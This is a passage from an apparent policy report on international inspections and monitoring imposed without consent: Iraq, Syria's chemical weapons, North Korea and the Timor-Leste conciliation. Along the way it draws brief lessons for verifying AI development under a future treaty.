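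Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies. In October 1997 it demanded that all Americans on UNSCOM's staff leave and that UNSCOM stop giving "cover" to the U-2. The complaints were partly true, though they were also convenient for a government with things to hide. UNSCOM relied on governments for staff and intelligence, and according to PBS, it hired Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, in 1991 to investigate more aggressively. Ritter resigned in August 1998 and later said that American agencies had used the inspections for their own purposes.

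In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to listen in on Iraqi military communications. By one account, American technicians had hidden the listening equipment in the relay system for UNSCOM's cameras without telling UNSCOM. US officials acknowledged some eavesdropping but said it was meant to help the inspectors find hidden weapons. The same intercepts could also have helped the United States choose bombing targets.

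Iraq's concealment began in 1991, years before the reported eavesdropping, so the spying does not explain it. But the spying did give other governments a good reason to stop defending UNSCOM.

### UNMOVIC and Resolution 1441

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during its dispute with North Korea. Blix made the inspectors UN civil servants, who could not take instructions from their own governments. States could give intelligence to UNMOVIC but would get none in return. Fry credits these rules with making UNMOVIC look much more impartial than UNSCOM had. On paper, the Council also gave UNMOVIC unrestricted access, with no exception for presidential sites.

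Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years. It changed its position in the autumn of 2002, while American and British forces were building up in the Gulf. On 8 November the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and gave inspectors the right to enter presidential palaces and freeze movement around a site. Inspections began on 27 November.

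According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months, and the IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it gave no notice of its visits and almost always got in promptly. The inspectors found 231 illegally imported missile engines and a few empty chemical warheads. They also ruled that the Al Samoud 2 missile exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under the inspectors' supervision.

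Interviews went less well, as inspectors asked to speak privately to 54 Iraqi scientists and saw only 14. Blix (2003) warned in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that anything such witnesses said under a totalitarian government was open to doubt.

Blix told the Council in June 2003 that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of continuing or revived weapons programmes. The long list of weapons that Iraq could not account for had not become shorter, but he said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items still existed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain had already drawn that conclusion. They could not persuade a majority of the Council that force was necessary (Congressional Research Service, 2003), and the invasion began on 19 March without a further resolution. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had had no stockpiles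 of banned weapons when the war began.

### Did coercion spoil cooperation?

One objection to imposed inspections is that a government under threat will do only what it must. Ekeus reported in October 1991 that Iraqi officials were generally cooperative about anything they had declared and obstructive about everything else. Blix's figures support this. Iraq had declared nearly all the weapons that UNSCOM saw destroyed, and most of the destruction took place in the first few years. After that, the inspectors mainly dismantled factories and equipment and argued with Iraq about the past.

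Iraq had, however, been disarmed. Fry judges both commissions "quite successful", and the search after the invasion supports that judgement. Iraq would probably not have declared its chemical weapons in 1991, or secretly destroyed others, if it had not expected inspections. The inspectors also exposed a biological programme that Iraq had denied for four years.

The reply is stronger on disarmament, but the objection holds for trust. Coercion got rid of the weapons without convincing the United States that they were gone. To convince it, Iraq would have needed to keep records, open its archives and let its scientists talk freely, and inspectors could not force a frightened government to do those things well. The same problem would be serious for AI, because a developer can delete a model's files but cannot easily prove that it kept no copy.

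### Could it work against a state with a veto?

Inspectors entered Iraq because the country had lost a war, needed relief from sanctions and feared more bombing, and because the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed on what they wanted from it. Such agreement was unusual even then. The Soviet Union, a former patron of Iraq, was in its last months and was cooperating with the United States.

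The Security Council's agreement on Iraq weakened during the 1990s. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the divided Council grew "progressively more timid" towards Iraq. France helped to bomb Iraq in 1993 but not in 1998, and it abstained with Russia and China when the Council created UNMOVIC. The inspection mandate outlasted the agreement because it had no expiry date. Russia could close the OSCE's mission in Ukraine by refusing to renew it, but Council members sympathetic to Iraq would have needed a new resolution to end the inspections or the embargo, and the United States could have vetoed it.

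The United States or China could veto such a mandate. Both have nuclear weapons, so threatening to bomb their data centres until they admitted inspectors would risk a nuclear war. Neither is likely to be negotiating a ceasefire after a crushing defeat. Economic pressure is the only one of Iraq's four conditions that other states could partly recreate, since they don't need a Council vote to refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment. But the embargo on Iraq bound every UN member and cut off most of the country's income. A group of states acting without the Council could do much less damage to an economy as large as China's or America's, and either country could retaliate.

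A smaller state with large data centres would be more exposed to inspections imposed by the Security Council, unless a permanent member wanted to protect that state or the companies renting its computers.

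## Chemical weapons in Syria: investigators created by majority vote

The Security Council could impose inspectors on Iraq because its permanent members agreed to do so. Their agreement on Syria did not last, and Russia used its veto to end a UN inquiry into who was carrying out chemical attacks there. In June 2018 other governments moved the task of identifying the attackers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where no state has a veto, by outvoting Russia and Syria. Syria refused to admit the new investigators, but they still identified its air force as responsible for chemical attacks.

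The OPCW, based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its 193 member states (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*) all sit in a Conference that meets every year, and they elect an Executive Council of 41 members. The Technical Secretariat, a permanent staff under a Director-General, conducts the inspections.

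### An inspection nobody has asked for

*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection "anywhere without delay" in another member's territory. The Director-General need only give the accused state 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access, but it may not refuse the inspection, because it agreed to such inspections when it joined the treaty. The IAEA's special inspections, by contrast, need the state's agreement at the time.

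The voting rule also favours the inspectors. The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if 31 of its 41 members, three quarters of the total, decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. For years, the United States accused Iran of breaking the treaty, but it never requested an inspection. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, points out that the Director-General cannot start one, so a government has to accuse another openly. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) observes that governments have not been willing to do this when a great power backs the suspect. It proposes that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically,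 so that no government has to make the accusation.

Article IX probably deters some governments from requesting inspections. The accuser must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. Afterwards, the Executive Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost. If the host has moved the evidence in time, the inspectors may appear to clear the host.

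*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. A request would have clearly obliged Syria to admit inspectors, though its later treatment of investigators suggests that it might have refused.

### Syria joins under threat

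In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. It did so under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid Western air strikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Two weeks later the Security Council passed Resolution 2118, which Russia did not block. The resolution obliged Syria to give the OPCW's staff "immediate and unfettered access" to any site or person they had reason to think important.

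Syria, like Iraq in 1991, had consented because it feared bombing. Iraq had accepted terms written for Iraq alone, but Syria joined a standing organisation as an ordinary member and accepted its voting rules.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries removed the declared chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them, but chemical attacks continued. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission investigated reports of these attacks and decided, case by case, whether somebody had used a chemical weapon, but it had no power to say who.

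### The inquiry that Russia ended

The Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to find out who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. By October 2017 the Mechanism had blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It had also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks.

Russia vetoed the extension of the Mechanism's mandate in November 2017, after the finding on Khan Shaykhun, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament. Like the OSCE's mission in Ukraine, the Mechanism needed renewing, so one objector could close it. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Russia also vetoed several attempts to replace it. The Fact-Finding Mission continued to confirm attacks, but no international body could now determine who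 was responsible. Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, called this a "major gap".

### The vote of June 2018

A group of mostly Western governments asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference. Britain, where a former Russian spy had been poisoned with a nerve agent that March, submitted a draft decision backed by 30 other countries. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records that the Conference defeated all five amendments and that Burundi put forward a rival text. On 27 June the British draft passed by 82 votes to 24, more than the two thirds it needed. Russia, Iran and Syria voted against it, according to Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018).

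The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, required the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered every case in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, unless the Joint Investigative Mechanism had already reported on it. The majority did not make this work depend on Syria's consent, but if an attack happens in any other country, the Director-General can help identify the perpetrators only if that country asks.

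Russia called the decision unlawful. It argued mainly that naming culprits was a matter for the Security Council, that the OPCW had exceeded its powers, and that 111 of the 193 members had not voted in favour (Orakhelashvili, 2020). China also thought the OPCW had overstepped its mandate. Syria's foreign ministry dismissed the "illegitimate so-called Investigation and Identification Team" (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Presses Syria on Chemical Weapons*).

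The majority replied in the text of the decision. The Convention allows the Conference to decide "any questions, matters or issues" within the treaty's scope and requires it to review whether members comply. The Secretariat carries out verification and must report doubts it cannot resolve. The decision also cites a passage of the treaty's Verification Annex under which inspectors report anything that might identify the origin of a chemical weapon. It acknowledges that the Security Council has "primary responsibility" for peace and security, which does not exclude a role for other bodies.

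Russia's point about the 111 members is weak, because the two-thirds rule applies to votes cast, not to total membership. The argument about powers is stronger, because the treaty does not provide for a standing team to name culprits, and in 2015 governments had gone to the Security Council to get one. But the Convention forbids its members to use chemical weapons, and the OPCW could hardly review compliance with that ban if it could establish that someone had used sarin but not who. The team's narrow mandate also supports the majority's case, because the team only establishes facts and leaves any formal finding that a state broke the treaty to the member states.

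Syria never consented to the team, but in 2013 it joined an organisation that can take decisions by a two-thirds majority of those voting. A state outside the Convention would have had a much stronger objection. Members of an AI treaty with the same voting rule could therefore create investigators over the opposition of the United States or China, but only if the objecting country had already joined.

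The vote did some damage to the organisation. Its five-yearly review conference ended in November 2018 without an agreed document because members could not settle on wording about Syria and attribution (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*).

### Douma, investigated from outside

The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It could not compel anyone to give it evidence, and Syria kept it out of the country while Bashar al-Assad was in power. One of its cases was an attack on Douma, a town about 10 km from Damascus, on the evening of 7 April 2018. Government forces were then retaking the town after a five-year siege.

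Syria had let the Fact-Finding Mission into Douma. The OPCW (2018) said the team reached Damascus on 14 April 2018 but could not enter the town until 21 April because of the security situation. The team took samples in the town, and gathered more samples and interviewed witnesses in a neighbouring country. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas.

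The identification team began its own inquiry in January 2021. It asked Syria for information and access and got no answer. The most important objects were two yellow gas cylinders, one from the roof of an apartment block and the other from a bed in an empty flat nearby. Syria had moved both to what it called a "secure location". In July 2021 it told the OPCW that they no longer existed. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports Syria's claim that Israeli missiles had destroyed them.

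The team had to rely on evidence the OPCW already held and evidence it could collect abroad. Its January 2023 report (OPCW, 2023) drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements and more than 19,000 files. The team interviewed 27 witnesses itself and took the other 39 statements from the Fact-Finding Mission and other bodies. It did not approach anyone if contact might put them in danger.

Because the scene was closed, the investigation relied heavily on the chain of custody, the written record of who had held each sample and when. OPCW staff sealed and coded the samples and took them to the organisation's laboratory in the Netherlands. Chemists there divided them and sent them to outside laboratories along with control samples, some containing the substance in question and some not, to check that the results were reliable. The outside laboratories checked the seals again on arrival. When other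 people had collected the material, the team looked for photographs, video or testimony to show where it came from, and had specialists examine the location and metadata of the image files.

Syria and Russia said that armed groups and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the attack. The team tested that idea against several kinds of evidence:

- **Chemistry.** Pine-type wood in both buildings carried the same chemical traces of chlorine gas. Heavily chlorinated compounds lay close to the cylinder on the roof, and more lightly chlorinated ones down in the street. Household bleach would not have left this pattern. A forger would also have had to guess which spots the inspectors would sample.
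- **Gas movement.** Two independent computer models of how the gas spread matched what survivors described. Some of the dead had apparently run upstairs from the basement, following the usual advice to seek higher ground in a chemical attack, and met the gas coming down.
- **Impact.** Experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two institutions dropped test cylinders. The damage to the roof of the apartment block required a fall of at least 175 metres. In the empty flat the cylinder had been moving forward too slowly to have come from an aeroplane, which left a helicopter.
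- **Flights.** Satellite images showed helicopters at Dumayr, a Syrian air base 8 to 15 minutes' flight from Douma. Flight observers logged five taking off between 19:00 and 19:40, and witnesses saw five circling over the town.

The team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter from Dumayr had dropped both cylinders. It was operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit. The cylinder on the roof burst and killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name.

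The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which is usual for commissions of inquiry and lower than a criminal court would require. Even by that standard, the team could not tell whether one helicopter or two had carried the cylinders, or who had given the order. At least two sources said that officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening, but the team could not corroborate this and did not rely on it. Russia objected that Syrian helicopters never flew below 2,000 metres over towns, while the team calculated that this one was below 1,000. Flight records might have settled the point, but neither government supplied any.

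Douma is only a partial example of working without consent, because 68 of the 70 samples came from visits that Syria had allowed in 2018. Kafr Zeita is a clearer one. A chlorine cylinder injured 35 identified people there in October 2016, and the Fact-Finding Mission obtained the cylinder six months later. The identification team never reached the town, yet the OPCW (2026) again found reasonable grounds to blame a Syrian air force helicopter. By then Assad had fallen and the new government had handed over some documents, but most of the investigation had taken place without any help from Syria.

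Investigators can learn about a chemical attack from survivors and wreckage that the attacker does not control, but a training run in a closed data centre leaves no such evidence. Outside investigators would probably be much better at tracing an AI system that had caused damage in other countries than at finding one that its developer had never released.

### Suspension, and what access revealed

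In April 2021, days after the team blamed Syria for a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib, the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria, Russia and China opposed the decision and 34 members abstained, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The OPCW had never punished a member this way, but the team still did not gain access to Syria.

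Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government promised full access. The OPCW has kept staff in Damascus since October 2025. Its *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that OPCW teams had visited eight places that Syria had never declared. Former weapons experts had told them more about what the old government left out. The OPCW had also asked for military logs and flight records, which investigators had lacked in the Douma case.

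In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. According to Defence24, these were empty casings, not bombs filled with sarin.

The OPCW had known for years that Syria's declaration was false. Its Conference concluded this in 2018 from the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, which Syria could not have carried out if it had given up its whole stock. But the OPCW could not infer from this where the remaining weapons were. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has information pointing to more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

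The work has been slow even with Syria's cooperation. Some sites are in dangerous areas, and Syria's delegate told the Security Council that mines were among the problems. Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's report from the OPCW's November conference, *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Early that month, inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. Of the 26 questions the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still open when Defence24 published its analysis after the August destruction.

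## North Korea: monitoring a state from outside

North Korea has kept IAEA inspectors out since April 2009 and has tested nuclear weapons five times since then. In Syria, investigators could at least use samples from visits the government had allowed, but outsiders have to monitor North Korea from abroad. One international body listens for its nuclear tests. A UN inquiry questioned people who had escaped the country, and two successive teams have tracked how it evades UN sanctions.

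### A test ban that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, bans every nuclear explosion. It takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have all signed and ratified it, so any one of them can keep it out of force for everybody. CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for the treaty to take effect, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

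The signatories did not wait for them. The signatories' Preparatory Commission, usually called the CTBTO, has spent years building the monitoring network that the treaty calls for. It has nearly 300 staff in Vienna and an annual budget of about $130 million. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* shows a planned total of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and more than 90% of these facilities are already running.

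Some of the countries that host monitoring stations are among the nine that must still ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, but it still runs its 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna, as Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). A US station at Lajitas, Texas, helped record North Korea's 2013 nuclear test.

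The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, although it was only about 60% complete during the first in 2006. Twenty-two stations registered that test, and analysts could place it only within an area of 880 km². The CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) reported that 96 stations detected the third test and that analysts narrowed its location to an area of 181 km². North Korea's refusal to sign did not prevent detection, because the country could not stop the shock waves from reaching sensors abroad.

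### How the network recorded the 2017 test

North Korea's largest nuclear test took place on 3 September 2017. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), 36 seismic stations supplied the first automatic detection. Member states received the data immediately and a first automatic analysis about an hour later. Over the next two days, analysts used readings from 131 seismic stations to narrow the location to 109 km² around North Korea's known test site. They also raised the estimated magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1.

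Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground, which show when and where an event happened and how large it was. Analysts can usually also tell an explosion from an earthquake, because an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. The 2017 signals were consistent with a man-made explosion. Eight and a half minutes later the stations recorded a second, much weaker event at about the same place. It was not an explosion, and evidence gathered over the following months suggested that the cavity left by the bomb had collapsed.

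Infrasound stations pick up sound too low for people to hear. When the ground above an explosion shakes, it pushes the air and creates waves that can travel hundreds of kilometres. *A Seismo-Acoustic Analysis* studied signals from the 2017 test that reached a station in Russia 401 km away. Infrasound is most useful for explosions in the open air, but for an underground test it mainly supports the seismic record.

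Neither kind of station can prove that an explosion was nuclear, so the CTBTO also needs radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. An underground nuclear explosion produces radioactive xenon, which can seep up through the rock and drift for thousands of kilometres. CTBTO (2013) reported that a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, detected two forms of xenon 55 days after the 2013 test. Their proportions pointed to nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier. Weather records showed that the gas could have come from the test site, though analysts still had to rule out a reactor as the source.

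The CTBTO's network detected no xenon from the 2017 test, the biggest it had recorded. The CTBTO had said it could classify the explosion as nuclear only once it detected radioactivity, so its network never confirmed that the test was nuclear. The treaty leaves the final judgement to member states in any case. Few can have had much doubt that it was nuclear, because North Korea had announced the test and the explosion was equal to hundreds of thousands of tons of TNT.

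A small test that a government denied would be much harder to prove. According to Floyd's *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026), the network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States has accused China of testing secretly on 22 June 2020. The network recorded two events that day, twelve seconds apart, both far below 500 tons. Floyd said these data alone could not establish the cause, according to RIA Novosti's *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026).

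The treaty provides for on-site inspections to address such doubts, in which a team searches the area for physical evidence. Members can request an inspection only after the treaty enters into force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russians, were rehearsing one in Namibia, but they have no right to carry out a real inspection anywhere. North Korea is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty for it to enter into force, so inspectors could go there under the treaty only after North Korea had agreed to join it.

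### An inquiry that North Korea refused to admit

Abuse in a prison camp produces no shock wave that other countries can detect, but some victims eventually get out. In March 2013 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states with no veto, created a commission of inquiry on North Korea. It was the first such commission the Council had set up without a vote, according to the Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014). Michael Kirby, a retired Australian judge, led the commission, and the other two members were Sonja Biserko of Serbia and Marzuki Darusman of Indonesia.

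North Korea announced that it would "totally reject and disregard" the resolution. The commission asked North Korea's diplomats in Geneva, and then its leader, Kim Jong-un, for permission to visit, but was never let into the country. It also invited North Korea to send representatives to its hearings, where they could have examined the evidence and requested permission to ask questions. North Korea did not reply, and its state news agency accused the witnesses of making things up.

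The commission therefore gathered its evidence outside North Korea. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified at public hearings in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and the commission put the recordings and transcripts online. It also held more than 240 confidential interviews, mostly with people who feared for relatives still in North Korea. It generally took public testimony only from people with no close family left there, and it turned some volunteers away because the risk of reprisals was too high.

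The commission used the standard of "reasonable grounds", which the OPCW's investigators later used in Syria. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) defines this as a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that something had happened. On that basis the commission found systematic, widespread and gross violations, many of which amounted to crimes against humanity. It judged North Korea mainly against four human rights treaties that the country had joined voluntarily, although North Korea never consented to the inquiry itself.

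The commission can be criticized for relying on people who had fled. It acknowledged that most witnesses had a poor opinion of the North Korean government. No more than 30,000 people had left the country and could serve as witnesses, and most came from provinces bordering China, so the commission knew less about the rest of the country. Escapees also took a long time to reach safety and find the courage to speak, so the commission could not confirm many of the most recent allegations.

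In January 2015 one of the best-known witnesses, Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted that he had misrepresented important parts of his life in a prison camp. North Korea declared the commission's findings invalid. Kirby told the South China Morning Post that the retraction was not significant for the report, and according to NK News he later called Shin's testimony a "minor element" that the report mentioned about twice. Experts interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Celebrated Korean gulag defector changes story. Does that change the truth?* thought the evidence about the camps would stand because dozens of other people had described them.

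Kirby was probably right about the main findings. The commission had confirmed from commercial satellite images that four of the camps existed, and one unreliable witness among more than 300 did not change that. But the commission was working from outside the country, so although it checked Shin's identity and had him affirm that he was telling the truth, it could not visit the camp to test his story. Testimony from people who escaped is also better evidence that abuses took place than of how common they were across the country.

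The UN has continued this work from South Korea, where its human rights office has had staff since 2015. For a review of the years since the inquiry, the office interviewed another 314 victims and witnesses who had left the North (OHCHR, 2025).

### The Panel of Experts and the Russian veto

Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council passed ten resolutions imposing sanctions on North Korea. The resolutions still bind every UN member. In 2009 the Council created a Panel of Experts to investigate breaches. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the UN Secretary-General appointed the panel's eight members, and they published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024.

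The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate regularly, and for 14 years it did so unanimously. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the next renewal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records a vote of 13 to 1, with China abstaining. The Panel closed at the end of April.

Russia argued that the sanctions had failed and were hurting ordinary North Koreans, and that the Panel had become a Western weapon, recycling newspaper headlines and judging poor-quality photographs. It had offered to renew the Panel if the Council put a one-year limit on the sanctions. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed", and the United States said that the Panel had started to report on Russia's own breaches.

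Russia had a point about the sanctions, since North Korea had kept building weapons under them, but that was an argument for changing them. The veto left them all in force and removed the people who reported breaches. The timing also supports the American explanation. Russia had been importing North Korean weapons since the autumn of 2023, and the Panel had begun to investigate. In the Panel's last month, three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv, and reportedly identified it as North Korean.

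### Eleven states take over

In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Russia cannot veto it because no UN body created it.

The team has published three reports. The first, MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), covered the trade that the Panel had been investigating. According to the report, North Korea sent Russia up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. North Korea also sent more than 11,000 soldiers, which both governments later confirmed. Some of the best evidence came from Ukraine, where a British research group, Conflict Armament Research, found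 Korean lettering on parts of a missile. Another missile had parts stamped "113", which may stand for 2024 in the North Korean calendar.

In October 2025 the team reported on computer crime and North Korean IT workers abroad. The United States updated the figures in January 2026 and put North Korea's 2025 cryptocurrency thefts at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

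MSMT's most recent report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared in September. The Security Council had ordered all countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019. The team estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia. They earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and it kept 80% to 90% of their wages. Some were making military drones in Russian factories.

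### What the new team lost

The Panel worked for the Security Council, but the MSMT represents only the United States and ten of its partners. North Korea calls it "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to ThePrint's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026). North Korea would probably reject any monitor, but some members of the Council also seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The forecast suggests that the team could admit more states and explain more about how it works. The eleven governments themselves want the Panel back, as they repeated in the FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report*.

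The MSMT also has a weaker claim to other countries' information than the Panel had. When the Security Council created the Panel, it urged all states to supply it with evidence. The Council has not asked anyone outside the MSMT's eleven members to help the team. Those members may well share more intelligence with each other than they would have given to the UN, but readers can do little to check it. The arms report attributes most of its claims to "an MSMT participating state" without naming the state or explaining how it knew.

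Independent estimates can differ widely from the team's. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public data, calculated that Russian ships carried 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds from North Korea between August 2023 and March 2025. One MSMT government gave a figure of 9 million for 2024 alone, although the Centre counted only two calibres. The team published both figures.

For its report on workers, the team took more care to hear from others. It warned 35 countries before publication that it would name them, and it printed replies that contained new information. Its highest estimate of the number of workers was still almost three times its lowest.

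### Whose help the monitors needed

None of this work required North Korea's consent, but it did depend on other governments. South Korea, Japan, Britain and the United States helped the human rights commission of inquiry find venues and interpreters and kept its hearings safe. China would not let the commission visit the border region, where it had hoped to interview North Koreans in detention. Governments with better satellites than the commercial ones refused to share their images of the prison camps. The CTBTO would have a similar problem if enough host countries switched off their monitoring stations.

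The monitors also relied on evidence that crossed North Korea's border, such as shock waves, refugees, missile wreckage and workers, but much of the weapons programme stays inside the country. In April 2026 the IAEA's director general could say only that North Korea had "a few dozen" warheads and was probably building another enrichment plant. An AI training run would give outsiders even less evidence.

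Better information has not changed what North Korea does. It carried out five more nuclear tests after the CTBTO's network detected the first, and in June 2026 it unveiled a new plant for making nuclear material. In October, the eleven MSMT states and the European Union called for continued enforcement of the sanctions, and North Korea dismissed their statement as a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

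The reports have had more effect on other governments. The same statement welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's computer crime and its workers abroad. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean workers between 2023 and 2025, though about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026. There is no evidence that monitoring caused the departures. Russia's veto is better evidence that monitoring matters, since Russia would have had little reason to close the Panel if its reports had not harmed Russia.

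## Timor-Leste and Australia: a conciliation started by one side

Other governments can monitor North Korea without its permission, but they need its agreement to settle anything with it. Timor-Leste likewise needed Australia's agreement to fix a permanent maritime boundary, which Australia resisted for years. In April 2016 Timor-Leste started a formal conciliation against Australia's wishes, and less than two years later the two governments signed a boundary treaty.

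This was the first use of compulsory conciliation under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the 1982 treaty that sets out countries' rights over the oceans. The fullest account of the case is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission* (2018). Five conciliators wrote it, with the Court, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, acting as their secretariat. Both governments commented on a draft, and the conciliators disclosed only what both allowed about the confidential talks. The report is therefore more informative about how the talks ran than about why each side gave way.

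### Why Timor-Leste could not go to court

Timor-Leste and Australia are about 243 nautical miles apart at the closest point. Each can claim the seabed out to at least 200 nautical miles, so their claims overlap in an area that contains oil and gas. Timor-Leste wanted the boundary on the median line, halfway between the coasts. Australia argued that the seabed boundary should take account of the Timor Trough, a trench averaging 2,840 metres deep that lies much closer to Timor than to Australia.

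After Timor-Leste became independent in May 2002, it and Australia shared petroleum revenue instead of settling a permanent maritime boundary. A treaty signed that month gave Timor-Leste 90% of the revenue from a joint area, but attributed only about a fifth of Greater Sunrise, the largest known gas resource, to that area. This gave Timor-Leste about 18% of the revenue from Greater Sunrise. A second treaty in 2006, known as CMATS, raised that share to half and postponed the question of a permanent boundary for what was meant to be 50 years.

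*The Hague to Arbitrate East Timor-Australia Maritime Dispute* (Marine Link, 2016) reports that Timor-Leste later accused Australia of spying on its diplomats and said this made their recent agreements flawed. In 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration over whether CMATS was valid. That December Australia seized papers from the Canberra office of one of Timor-Leste's lawyers, and it agreed to return them only after Timor-Leste went to the International Court of Justice.

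None of these cases could set a boundary. The Convention usually lets one member take another to a court or tribunal over what its rules mean, but Article 298 allows members to opt out for certain subjects, including sea boundaries. Australia opted out in March 2002, two months before Timor-Leste's independence. It also stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over boundary disputes.

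### What Australia had already accepted

A country that opts out of court under Article 298 must still accept conciliation, which is a weaker process. Either side can demand it under Annex V of the Convention if a boundary dispute arose after the Convention took effect and the two sides have not reached agreement within a reasonable time. There is a large exception for disputes that depend on who owns a piece of land.

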